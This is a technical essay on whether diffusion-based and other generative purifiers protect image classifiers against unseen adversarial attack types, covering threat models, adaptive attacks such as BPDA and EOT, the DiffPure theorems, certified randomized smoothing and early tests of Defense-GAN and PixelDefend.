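# Does generative purification defend against unseen attack types?

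## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberate change to the picture, often one no person would notice, can make a neural network assign the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The argument here concerns two of the several types of defence against such pictures. Adversarial training makes the classifier harder to fool, while generative purification cleans the picture before the classifier receives it.

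In adversarial training, the defender generates adversarial examples while training the network and teaches it to label them correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gave the method its usual form, in which the defender searches a permitted set of changes for the one that raises the classifier's loss the most, adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point, and repeats. The defender has to choose the permitted set in advance, and the protection often fails outside it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested a network of this kind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. It labelled 49.0% of test pictures correctly under the type of attack used in training, and 4.8% under an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values.

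A generative purifier is a model trained on clean images that rewrites each input to resemble them, leaving the classifier unchanged. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early examples. The best known is DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DiffPure, claims that purification methods "do not make assumptions on the form of attack" and so can defend existing classifiers against unseen threats, because purifiers are "trained independently from both threat models and classifiers". Nie and colleagues acknowledge that earlier purifiers performed worse than adversarial training, especially against attackers who knew the whole defence, and they blame the generative models of the time.

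Blau, Kawar and colleagues went a little further in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (2022). Their purifier and classifier were both trained only on clean images, so they conclude that the system is "inherently threat model agnostic".

### Noise, denoise, classify

DiffPure handles each picture in three steps. The first adds random Gaussian noise to the input x_a, which may or may not be adversarial:

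x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε

Here ε is the noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion timestep t\* rises from 0 to 1, so a larger t\* means more noise and less picture. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives a linear noise schedule for a CIFAR-10 diffusion model of the same kind. On that schedule, with pixel values running from −1 to 1, t\* = 0.1 scales the pixel values down by about 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. A common limit on the attacker, 8/255 of the full range, allows a shift of about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is about five times larger than the change it has to mask.

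The second step removes the noise. The diffusion model runs the noising process backwards from t\* to 0 by solving

dx = −½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

where β(t) is the rate at which noise enters, s is the network's estimate of the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable, and dw is fresh randomness at every step. Nie and colleagues use steps of 0.001, so t\* = 0.1 costs a hundred passes through the network. In the third step an ordinary classifier labels the result.

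Blau and colleagues use two extremes to explain why the choice of t\* matters so much. With no noise, the purifier returns its input with the perturbation intact. With full noise, it returns a plausible picture of something else, which the classifier mislabels. A useful setting lies between the two, with enough noise to mask the perturbation but not so much that the object's class is lost.

### What the attacker may do

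A threat model is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as {z ∈ D : d(x, z) ≤ ε}, the set of valid images z whose distance d from the original image x is at most the budget ε. Here ε is a number, not the noise it stood for earlier. The attacker succeeds on an image by finding any z in the set that the classifier mislabels.

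Most published results use one of two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, max |z_i − x_i|. A budget of 8/255 allows every colour value of every pixel to change simultaneously by up to 8 steps out of 255. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √Σ(z_i − x_i)², and CIFAR-10 studies usually allow 0.5 or 1. Each budget allows some changes that the other excludes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, which exceeds an L2 budget of 1. But an L2 budget of 1 allows an attacker to change one value from black to full brightness, which far exceeds the L-infinity budget.

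Both distances treat an attack as something added to pixel values. StAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves the pixels. It gives each pixel i of the new picture a displacement (Δu_i, Δv_i) and fills that pixel with the colour found at the displaced position in the original, interpolating between the four nearest pixels. The attacker then looks for the displacement field that minimises

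L_adv + τ · L_flow

The term L_adv rewards a wrong label. L_flow is a smoothness penalty that sums √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²) over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q. Neighbours that move together add nothing to the penalty, so the image bends gently instead of tearing. Xiao and colleagues point out that shifting an image by a single pixel leaves it looking the same but produces a large L2 distance. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a defence built around L2 balls to handle such changes. Later evaluations also cap the size of the displacement, at 0.05 in Nie and colleagues' tests.

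ReColorAdv, from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), applies one smooth function to every colour in the picture, so that all the reds, for example, lighten together, instead of adding a separate change to each pixel.

### How to read a robust-accuracy figure

Standard accuracy is the share of clean test pictures that a system labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack, and the figure depends on how good the attack was. The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the permitted set if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

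x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + η · sign ∇L(x_k))

The operator Π pulls the picture back into the allowed set, η is the step size, and the sign function is used in the L-infinity version. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard battery, combines two self-tuning versions of PGD, another gradient attack (FAB), and Square Attack, which only queries the system and uses no gradients. A picture counts as robust if it survives all four. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence and expressly do not claim that it is the ultimate attack.

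An adaptive attack is one that the attacker optimises against the whole defended system, including the purifier. PGD needs a gradient through every step between the input and the label, and a purifier adds many steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to handle components that have no usable gradient. For a purifier, the attacker runs the real purifier on the forward pass but treats it as the identity function on the backward pass. This is a tolerable approximation because a purifier's output looks much like its input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that it often works against denoising layers. If the defence is random, the attacker can also use EOT, which averages the gradient over many runs of the defence. Nie and colleagues averaged over 20 runs.

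A random purifier with many steps is hard to attack properly for two reasons. First, the attacker knows how the defence draws its noise but not which noise it will draw, so the perturbation has to work on average, and a gradient from one run may point the wrong way. Second, a hundred chained passes through a network behave like one extremely deep network, whose gradients can vanish or explode, and the memory needed to compute them directly grows with every pass. Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. Lee and Kim object that the method's accuracy depends on the underlying numerical solver.

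The computation required also limits the sample size. Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which leaves a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

A weak attack makes the published robust accuracy too high. If the gradient is poor, for example, the attack fails on pictures it could have broken. Sampling error can move the figure either way, but apart from that, the figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven seemed strong because their gradients were unusable. Better attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Athalye and colleagues also note that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas "a defender must show no attack can succeed".

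### Three senses of "unseen"

Authors use the word "unseen" for at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about purifiers comes from sliding between them.

An attack can be *unseen in training*, meaning that it played no part in fitting the weights. This is true of every attack on DiffPure, since both of its networks learned from clean images. Other work uses the phrase more loosely. Laidlaw and colleagues count any threat model as unseen if the network was not trained against it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) applies this usage to purifiers. It compares three that were fine-tuned under the L-infinity norm and treats L2 and L1 attacks as unseen (L1 is the sum of all the absolute changes). Those purifiers had trained on adversarial examples, but not on L1 or L2 ones.

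*Unseen in tuning* is a stricter condition, under which no attack helped to choose the settings either. DiffPure's position is weaker here because Nie and colleagues found that the best timestep, t\*, differed between threat models. Their text gives 0.075 for L-infinity, 0.1 for L2 and 0.15 for StAdv, although their main CIFAR-10 tables swap the first two values. Either way, finding these optima requires running the attacks. For their comparison across attack types, they rightly held t\* at a single value, 0.125, but that value lies within the range they had found using those same attacks. Lee and Kim argue that because diffusion models train without adversarial examples, "proper validation of hyperparameters is impossible in general". A defender must therefore either guess t\* or tune it with some attack in mind.

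The remaining sense concerns the attacker's ignorance, not the defender's. An attack is *blind to the defence* if the attacker computed it against the classifier alone, without knowing about the purifier. Many researchers call this a grey-box attack. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) concludes that diffusion purification neutralises perturbations "across different threat models", but its classifier test used L-infinity attacks of 4/255 on 1,024 ImageNet photographs, in what it calls a non-adaptive transfer setting. Accuracy measured this way can fall sharply once the attacker knows about the defence. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of attacks on web-shop pages, accuracy with plain JPEG compression was 40.0% against attackers who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against attackers who did. JPEG compression is not a generative purifier, but the same gap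 can occur with any preprocessing step.

DiffPure is trained without any attacks, but that alone does not show that it can defend against unseen ones. An undefended classifier is also trained only on clean pictures, and the one that Laidlaw and colleagues tested classified 94.8% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but 0.0% under each of the L-infinity, L2 and StAdv attacks. If a purifier resists unseen attacks, the reason must be what it does to the picture, and that mechanism relies on its own assumptions. Nie and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as small local structures that noise will smooth away, and the setting t\* determines how large a change the noise can cover. They also concede that the method cannot handle colour-related corruptions. "No assumptions on the form of attack" is therefore accurate about the training but too strong as a description of the defence.

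### What a demonstration would need

An experiment cannot cover attacks that nobody has invented, but it can still test the claim in a way that could count against it. Such a test has four requirements.

The purifier's configuration has to stay the same across all threat models. A defender cannot know in advance which attack will be used, so results obtained with a different t\* for each threat model do not show how the defence would perform in use.

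The threat models should also differ in kind. Blau and colleagues evaluated their defence at L-infinity budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 and L2 budgets of 1 and 2. All four threat models add a perturbation to pixel values, and within each norm the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Displacement and recolouring attacks test the claim much more broadly.

Each threat model then needs its own adaptive attack, developed with comparable effort. If the L-infinity attack were thorough and the StAdv attack weak, the purifier would look general even though only the L-infinity attack had tested it seriously.

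Last, the test should measure union robust accuracy, the share of pictures that survive every attack in the set. Reporting accuracy for each attack separately, or averaging across attacks, overstates robustness because a real attacker can pick whichever method works on a given picture. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the pictures misclassified under L2 attacks only partly overlapped with those misclassified under StAdv. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on several attack types together, scored 39.9% against L-infinity, 39.6% against L2, 20.3% against StAdv and 64.8% against ReColorAdv. These scores average about 41%, but the union accuracy was 14.7%. Without per-picture results, a reader can say only that union accuracy is no higher than the lowest single-attack accuracy, and it may be far lower.

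Good accuracy against a union of attacks is evidence of robustness only to those attacks. The best CIFAR-10 network in the same study reached 27.8% accuracy against the union of those four attacks without having trained on any of them. Its accuracy fell to 9.8% against an attack limited only by a learned measure of visual similarity, even though it had trained on a version of that attack that needs less computation.

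## What theory implies about unseen attacks

Experiments can only test existing attacks, so a claim of protection against all others needs a general argument. Papers on diffusion purifiers offer several, ranging from a remark about training to formal proofs. Only one of the proofs covers every attack of a given size, and it applies to a slower system than DiffPure.

### Independence from the attack

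The simplest argument, made for DiffPure, is that a purifier trained without any attacks is not tuned to a particular one, so it should defend against all of them.

A defence can treat all attacks alike by failing against every one, so the last step does not follow. The undefended classifier that scored 0.0% in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests was just as independent of the attacker. Purifiers can do as badly. Nie and colleagues placed NVAE, a generator that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, in front of a classifier that decides whether a celebrity is wearing eyeglasses. Together they labelled 99.43% of clean faces correctly, but 0.00% of faces attacked under an L-infinity budget of 16/255. DiffPure scored 90.63% on the same test. That figure may be too high because the attack (BPDA with EOT) used approximate gradients, but a better attack would not raise NVAE's score. Neither generator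 had learned from attacks, so independence cannot explain the difference between them.

The earlier step, from "no attack in training" to "no attack favoured", is also doubtful. A diffusion model learns from clean pictures with one particular kind of corruption, Gaussian noise, added to them. Even when the training pictures are clean, a denoiser's performance can depend on the noise levels used in training. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports results for some CIFAR-10 denoisers that were each trained on a single noise level. When a denoiser trained only on noise of standard deviation 0.25 processed the pictures first, a standard classifier labelled 79.0% of them correctly at that level and 16.2% at twice that level. With a model trained on the full range of noise, the figures were 85.5% and 72.3%.

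Training a purifier without attacks removes one cause of narrow protection, because the purifier cannot overfit to a training attack as an adversarially trained network can. But this alone does not explain why it would resist a perturbation.

### How much the noise hides

Nie and colleagues look for that reason in the added noise. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of adversarial ones, and let p_t and q_t be the same distributions after noising up to time t. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily someone could tell samples of one distribution from samples of the other, and it is zero when the two are identical. Nie and colleagues prove that

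∂KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t = −½ β(t) · F(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

where F, the Fisher divergence, is the average squared gap between the directions in which the two densities rise. The divergence therefore falls as the noise grows, and it stops falling only when the distributions coincide. The proof requires smooth densities that fade quickly at the extremes, and nothing else about the attack. It covers displacement, recolouring and methods that nobody has invented.

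The theorem holds for any two distributions, which limits what it implies about purification. If p is a set of cat pictures and q a set of dog pictures, they also converge as noise is added. Purification works only if the perturbation disappears before the object's class does, and the theorem doesn't show which disappears first. It also doesn't give a rate of convergence, because the rate depends on F, which depends on the attack.

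Identical distributions would not be enough either. If an attacker could turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, in a collection with equal numbers of each, the altered collection would have the same distribution as the original. The KL divergence would be zero before anyone added noise, yet every label would be wrong. No small perturbation can do this, but the example shows that the theorem, which compares populations, does not guarantee that a defence will classify individual pictures correctly.

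For an individual picture, the divergence is easy to work out, although Nie and colleagues do not do so. By the formula in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), the source of DiffPure's CIFAR-10 network, the noised version of a picture x is a Gaussian with mean √α · x and variance 1 − α in every colour value. A perturbed copy x + d has the same variance, and its mean differs by √α · d. For two such Gaussians,

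KL = α‖d‖² / (2(1 − α))

*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) lists a noise rate β that rises linearly from 0.1 to 20 over the full process, and a network that takes pixel values from −1 to 1. At t\* = 0.125, the setting Nie and colleagues used to compare attack types, α is e^(−0.168), or about 0.845. An L2 change of 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes a change of 2 on the network's scale. The divergence is then 0.845 × 4 / (2 × 0.155), or about 11 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

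The KL divergence determines how well an ideal observer can tell the original picture from the perturbed one after noise is added. The observer has both pictures, sees a noisy copy of one chosen at random, and guesses which it came from. The best possible guess is right with probability Φ(√(KL/2)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The same calculation gives these results for four changes to a CIFAR-10 picture.

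| Change | L2 size (0–1 scale) | KL at t\* = 0.125 | Observer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 change of 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 nats | 88% |
| L2 change of 1 | 1.0 | 11 nats | 99% |
| 8/255 in every colour value | 1.74 | 33 nats | over 99.99% |
| Half-black, half-white picture shifted sideways by one pixel | 9.8 | about 1,050 nats | practically always |

In any single colour value, the noise is about seven times larger than an 8/255 change. But the change is present in 3,072 values, so the observer can combine the evidence from all of them. To reduce the observer's success to 55% for an L2 change of 1, t\* would have to be about 0.64, which would leave the picture with only an eighth of its contrast.

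The calculation shows that, at the settings in use, noise alone does not hide the perturbation from an observer who knows the original picture and the exact perturbation. Most of the protection must therefore come from the denoiser, which this theorem does not cover. The calculation does not show that DiffPure fails, because the purifier and the classifier are given neither the original picture nor the perturbation, and denoising may remove information that survives the noise.

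### A bound on the distance from the clean picture

Nie and colleagues' second theorem does include the denoiser. With high probability, the distance between the purified picture x̂ and the clean picture x satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S

Here γ is half the noise rate accumulated up to t\*. C grows with the number of colour values and the confidence required, and S is twice the score network's largest possible output.

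The bound's first term is the full size of the perturbation, and the other terms only add to it, so the bound cannot prove that the purifier removed any of the perturbation. As Nie and colleagues point out, the bound is lowest at t\* = 0, where the purifier returns the adversarial picture unchanged. They use the theorem only to argue that t\* should not be too large, and it is adequate for that purpose. Together, the two theorems make a compromise value of t\* plausible but do not determine that value.

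The bound is also loose. For CIFAR-10 at t\* = 0.125 and 95% confidence, the middle term alone is about 35 when pixel values are scaled from −1 to 1. That is ten times the largest change an 8/255 attack can make, and enough to move every colour value by nearly a third of its range. The proof uses only one fact about the score network, the cap on its output. An untrained network with the same cap would satisfy the same bound, so the theorem is not evidence that learning the distribution of clean images helps.

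The bound is particularly ill-suited to spatial attacks because it measures a perturbation by its Euclidean length. Shifting a half-black, half-white picture by one pixel adds 19.6 to the first term, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift. An L2 attack with a budget of 1 adds only 2.

### Certificates that hold for any attack within a radius

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the system's label for a given picture. The usual method for large networks is randomized smoothing. The defender makes many noisy copies of the picture, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Carlini and colleagues rely on a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the most common label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, the majority label stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

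R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.58.

The reasoning is similar to that of the observer's guessing game. A change to the input that is small compared with the noise level σ barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

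Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images, which makes p_A low and the radius small. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) solved this by putting a denoiser in front of the classifier. The guarantee still holds for the combination, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes, because the theorem makes no assumption about how each noisy copy is processed. Carlini and colleagues then used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. They solved σ² = (1 − α)/α to find the timestep at which the model's noise matches σ, then removed the noise in a single pass.

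In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) kept the method but denoised each noisy copy 40 times, using ten steps each time, and took a vote among the results. The table shows the percentage of test images that each system labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| L2 radius | CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10, *DensePure* | ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet, *DensePure* |
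|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.7 | 76.6 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 71.1 | 77.8 |
| 0.75 | 45.3 | 50.4 | – | – |
| 1.0 | 32.1 | 37.4 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| 1.5 | – | – | 38.1 | 54.6 |
| 2.0 | – | – | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| 3.0 | – | – | 13.1 | 25.8 |

Part of *DensePure*'s lead on ImageNet probably comes from differences in the test. When Xiao and colleagues reran the single-pass method, it certified 74.0% at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%.

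Only these results prove robustness to unseen attacks. The proof covers any change within the radius, whether the attacker adds to pixel values, displaces pixels, recolours the picture or does something new. A certified accuracy is a lower bound, up to a small statistical error from estimating p_A, so future attacks cannot reduce it as they can a robust accuracy measured by running attacks.

The guarantee covers any attack method, but only for changes up to a certain size. Each figure in the table is the best of three noise levels, so no single system achieved all the figures in a column. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system certified 63.0% of pictures at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.0, because a finite number of noisy copies can never establish that p_A is close enough to 1. Doubling the noise raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 32.1%, but lowered it at radius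 0.5 to 53.4% and reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 88.1% to 77.0%. The defender therefore still has to decide in advance how large an attack to prepare for.

The guarantee is also tied to the L2 norm. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) notes that the bound is tight for L2, so p_A and p_B alone cannot support a larger radius. An L-infinity attack that changes all n colour values by e has an L2 length of e√n, so an L2 radius R covers every L-infinity attack only up to R/√n. On CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, a radius of 0.5 guarantees protection up to 2.3/255. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so the same radius guarantees protection only up to 0.33/255, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. To cover Nie and colleagues' L-infinity tests, a certificate would need a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 (for 8/255) and 6.1 on ImageNet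 (for 4/255), but the table stops at 1.0 and 3.0. Certified systems may well resist larger L-infinity attacks in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

The proof also does not depend on the generative model, because the protection against unknown attacks comes from the Gaussian noise and the vote. It would hold with a poor denoiser, or with none, but the system would then certify few pictures. Carlini and colleagues describe their diffusion models as "trivial denoisers". They found that classifiers did better on pictures denoised in one pass than on the output of the full random denoising process, which tended to invent details.

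### Why the certificates do not cover DiffPure

DiffPure adds Gaussian noise, denoises and classifies, so one run is very much like one vote in a smoothed classifier. But DiffPure does not inherit the smoothed classifier's certificate. Xiao and colleagues, three of whom also worked on DiffPure, write that the method has "no provable guarantee", and Carlini and colleagues call its measured robustness "orthogonal" to their own results.

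What Carlini and colleagues certify is the majority label, and DiffPure returns the label from one run. Under the same theorem, after a change of length ‖d‖, a single run still gives the correct label with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖/σ)

At the edge of the certified radius, the vote is still just correct, but a single run may be wrong half the time when the runner-up holds all the remaining votes.

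DiffPure's noise at t\* = 0.125 corresponds to a σ of about 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. If DiffPure labels an unattacked picture correctly in 99.9% of runs, the formula guarantees a correct label in at least 77% of runs after an L2 change of 0.5, but only 6% after a change of 1. For the formula to guarantee a majority after a change of 1, DiffPure would have to mislabel the unattacked picture fewer than about 1.5 times in a million runs. The true success rate under attack could be far higher than these minimums, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

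Certification would also require measuring p_A for each picture. Carlini and colleagues did this with 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 picture and 10,000 of each ImageNet picture. At their reported speed of 825 pictures per second for CIFAR-10, certifying one picture takes about two minutes, even with single-pass denoising. DiffPure's denoising takes more than a hundred passes per copy at this setting.

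Voting matters for accuracy as well as for the proof. Xiao and colleagues found that more denoising steps raised certified accuracy on ImageNet when they took a vote among repeated denoisings, but lowered it when they didn't. They suspect that the extra randomness makes any single output more likely to be in the wrong class. DiffPure uses many random steps without a vote.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object to the certificates on practical grounds. An attacker can make imperceptible changes that exceed the certified radius, and certification takes thousands of runs per input, which is impractical for most applications. They therefore treat certified systems separately from ordinary purifiers. This is reasonable, but the claim that ordinary purifiers defend against unseen attacks then needs a different argument.

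### Projection onto natural images

The most common argument that purification should work against unseen attacks is geometric. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel patterns. This part is often called the natural manifold, and adversarial images lie just outside it. The purifier projects them back onto the manifold from any direction, so it does not need to know which attack was used.

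Xiao and colleagues give this picture a precise form. Suppose that the denoiser starts from the scaled adversarial picture √α · x_a and follows the exact reverse process, not a learned approximation to it. By Bayes' rule, it then produces a picture x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / (2σ²))

where p is the density of natural images and σ² is again (1 − α)/α. The output must be a natural image, because the product is zero wherever p is zero, and it is likely to be close to x_a. How the attacker arrived at x_a makes no difference.

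A natural image can still be an image of the wrong thing. For a simplified purifier that always returns the most probable output, Xiao and colleagues prove that the label is correct if every natural image x′ of another class satisfies

(x_a − x) · (x′ − x) < σ² log(p(x)/p(x′)) + ½‖x′ − x‖²

If x and x′ are equally probable, the condition means that x_a is closer to the original x than to x′. If x′ is more probable, the boundary moves towards x and a smaller change is enough to cross it. Even a perfect purifier of this kind therefore protects a picture only when images of other classes are far away or improbable. How far away they must be depends on a density that nobody knows for real photographs. The condition does not depend on the attack method, but because distance is Euclidean here too, it is easier to meet when the attack makes a small change in L2.

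A real purifier also has to use a learned score network. Xiao and colleagues address this in a further theorem, in which the KL divergence between the exact and learned output distributions equals the network's training loss. A well-trained network would then behave almost like the ideal one. But their proof begins with the network's error along denoising paths that start from the adversarial picture, while the training loss in the final formula averages the error over noised natural pictures. This substitution is harmless if the network is perfect, but if it has any error, an attacker can look for inputs on which the error is large, and a low average over natural pictures does not rule them out.

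Kassis and colleagues' main objection is that the projection argument is "paradoxical", because it assumes that the score network behaves correctly even though that network is itself a machine-learning model with exploitable flaws. Their rebuttal is right, since the argument was supposed to explain why a classifier with such flaws becomes safe behind a purifier, but it assumes that the purifier is free of them.

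Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem about attackers who follow the gradient of the classifier's output back through the purifier. They state that such an attacker optimises the entire denoising process and modifies the score network's parameters so that its outputs come from an adversarial distribution. This is puzzling if taken literally, since the attacker changes the picture and the network's weights stay fixed. They write the parameters as a function of the input to express that the network's behaviour at each step depends on what it receives. Their proof sketch rewrites the expected misclassification as an average over complete denoising paths and moves the gradient inside the average, which shows that the gradient passes through the score network at every step.

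This theorem is the chain rule in unusual notation. The purified image depends on the input through a series of denoising steps, so the gradient passes through all of them, and an attacker who follows it will influence what each step produces. Nie and colleagues had already used this fact to compute gradients through DiffPure with the adjoint method. The theorem is still a useful correction for anyone who thinks of the purifier as a fixed filter that an attacker can only try to evade.

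The theorem does not show that the attack will succeed. It specifies no attack budget or success rate, and it does not guarantee that gradient steps reach the maximum. The certified systems also consist of a diffusion model followed by a classifier, and an attacker can send gradients through both exactly as the theorem describes, yet no attack within the certified radius can change the majority label. The theorem alone therefore does not imply that a diffusion purifier is breakable. Kassis and colleagues' measurements are much stronger evidence for that conclusion.

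## Tests with attacks that ignored the purifier

The proofs give ordinary purifiers no guarantee, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments. Grey-box tests, also called transfer tests, take the least compute because they need no gradient through the purifier. Query attacks and BPDA do take the purifier into account, but they don't use its true gradient.

### Defense-GAN and PixelDefend

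Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built a purifier from a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. To purify an input x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

Defense-GAN searches for a generated picture G(z) close to the input x by taking a fixed number of gradient steps on z from each of several random starting points. It then gives the classifier the closest G(z) it found instead of x, so the classifier receives only pictures that the generator can produce. Samangouei and colleagues called the method "a defense against any attack" because it assumes nothing about how the attacker made the picture.

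Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Their black-box attacker could not see inside the classifier, so it trained a substitute network and used that to compute one large gradient step, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range. Across eight pairings of classifier and substitute, accuracy on MNIST fell to between 21.3% and 80.5% without a defense, but was between 88.4% and 93.6% with Defense-GAN. On Fashion-MNIST, the defended range was only 37.2% to 58.6%, although Samangouei and colleagues point out that changes this large make the clothes hard even for a person to recognise. They also ran white-box attacks, in which the attacker knew the classifier, the purifier and the purifier's random starting points. Under these attacks, accuracy with Defense-GAN was between 91.6% and 98.9% on MNIST.

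The white-box scores should have raised suspicion. An attacker with full knowledge can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker. Yet the one-step attack did less damage in the white-box test for all four classifiers on both datasets. The first classifier scored 98.8% on MNIST in the white-box test, against 93.1% and 91.4% in the two black-box tests. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored 87.9%, against 58.6% and 47.9%. The white-box attack probably had no useful gradient. Samangouei and colleagues knew that the search was hard to differentiate through but counted this as a strength.

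PixelDefend appeared at the same conference. It uses a model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and shifts the input towards values that are more probable under the model. Its developers also described it as agnostic to the attacking method, and they tested it mainly with attacks computed on the classifier alone. When Athalye and colleagues then attacked the whole system with BPDA, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95% to 9%, the lowest figure in Nie and colleagues' later comparison of purifiers.

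Defense-GAN held up better, partly because its projection was imperfect. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial pictures that the generator itself could draw, each very close to a correctly classified digit. A perfect projection would leave such a picture unchanged, so the classifier would still mislabel it. Defense-GAN's imperfect search spoiled many of these pictures, and a second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. Still, the pictures are a direct counterexample to the geometric argument for purification, because they show that adversarial pictures can lie on the generator's own manifold.

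### DiffPure against transferred and query attacks

Nie and colleagues also ran much harder tests on DiffPure than these, and reported the transfer results only as a supplement. They ran AutoAttack on the bare classifier and passed the resulting images to DiffPure. They also ran Square Attack directly on the defended system. The table compares these results, in percent, with accuracy on clean images and under their adaptive AutoAttack.

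| Test | Clean pictures | Transferred AutoAttack | Square Attack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 89.02 | 89.58 | 85.42 | 70.64 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.03 | 90.37 | 88.02 | 78.58 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 67.79 | 67.01 | 62.88 | 40.93 |

The transferred attacks reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.00% in all three settings but did no measurable damage against DiffPure. The defended system scored slightly higher under the L-infinity attack than on clean pictures, which is a sampling effect, since the accuracy figure under attack comes from only 512 pictures. An attacker who tunes a perturbation to an exact pattern of pixels has no reason to expect it to work after a purifier has redrawn them.

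Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that push the output towards a wrong label. Because it queries the defended system, it takes the purifier into account, but only through the outputs. Nie and colleagues use it to check for gradient masking, a fault in which a defence hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial pictures. They reason that if DiffPure had this fault, a gradient-free attack should succeed more often than a gradient-based one. Square Attack did not, and they conclude that the results "directly show DiffPure's insensitivity to gradient masking".

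That conclusion is too strong. If Square Attack had done better, it would have exposed masking, but its failure could mean that both attacks were weak. Square Attack was weaker even without a purifier. Under the L2 budget, it left the bare classifier with 21.42% accuracy, while AutoAttack left it with zero. DiffPure's randomness makes the search harder. The attack compares the output before and after each change, but the purifier draws fresh noise each time, so an apparent improvement may be luck. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) later used full gradients and many more steps to bring DiffPure's accuracy in the first of these settings below 50%.

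Nie and colleagues also tried the reverse of a transfer test, with an attacker who ignored the classifier. This attacker looked for small changes that made the diffusion model's output differ as much as possible from its input. DiffPure kept 85.04% accuracy under the L-infinity budget and 90.82% under the L2 budget. When the same algorithm attacked the purifier and classifier together, accuracy fell to 75.91% and 84.83%. The attacker evidently does better by steering the purified picture towards something the classifier will mislabel than by only disturbing it, but this requires knowing both parts.

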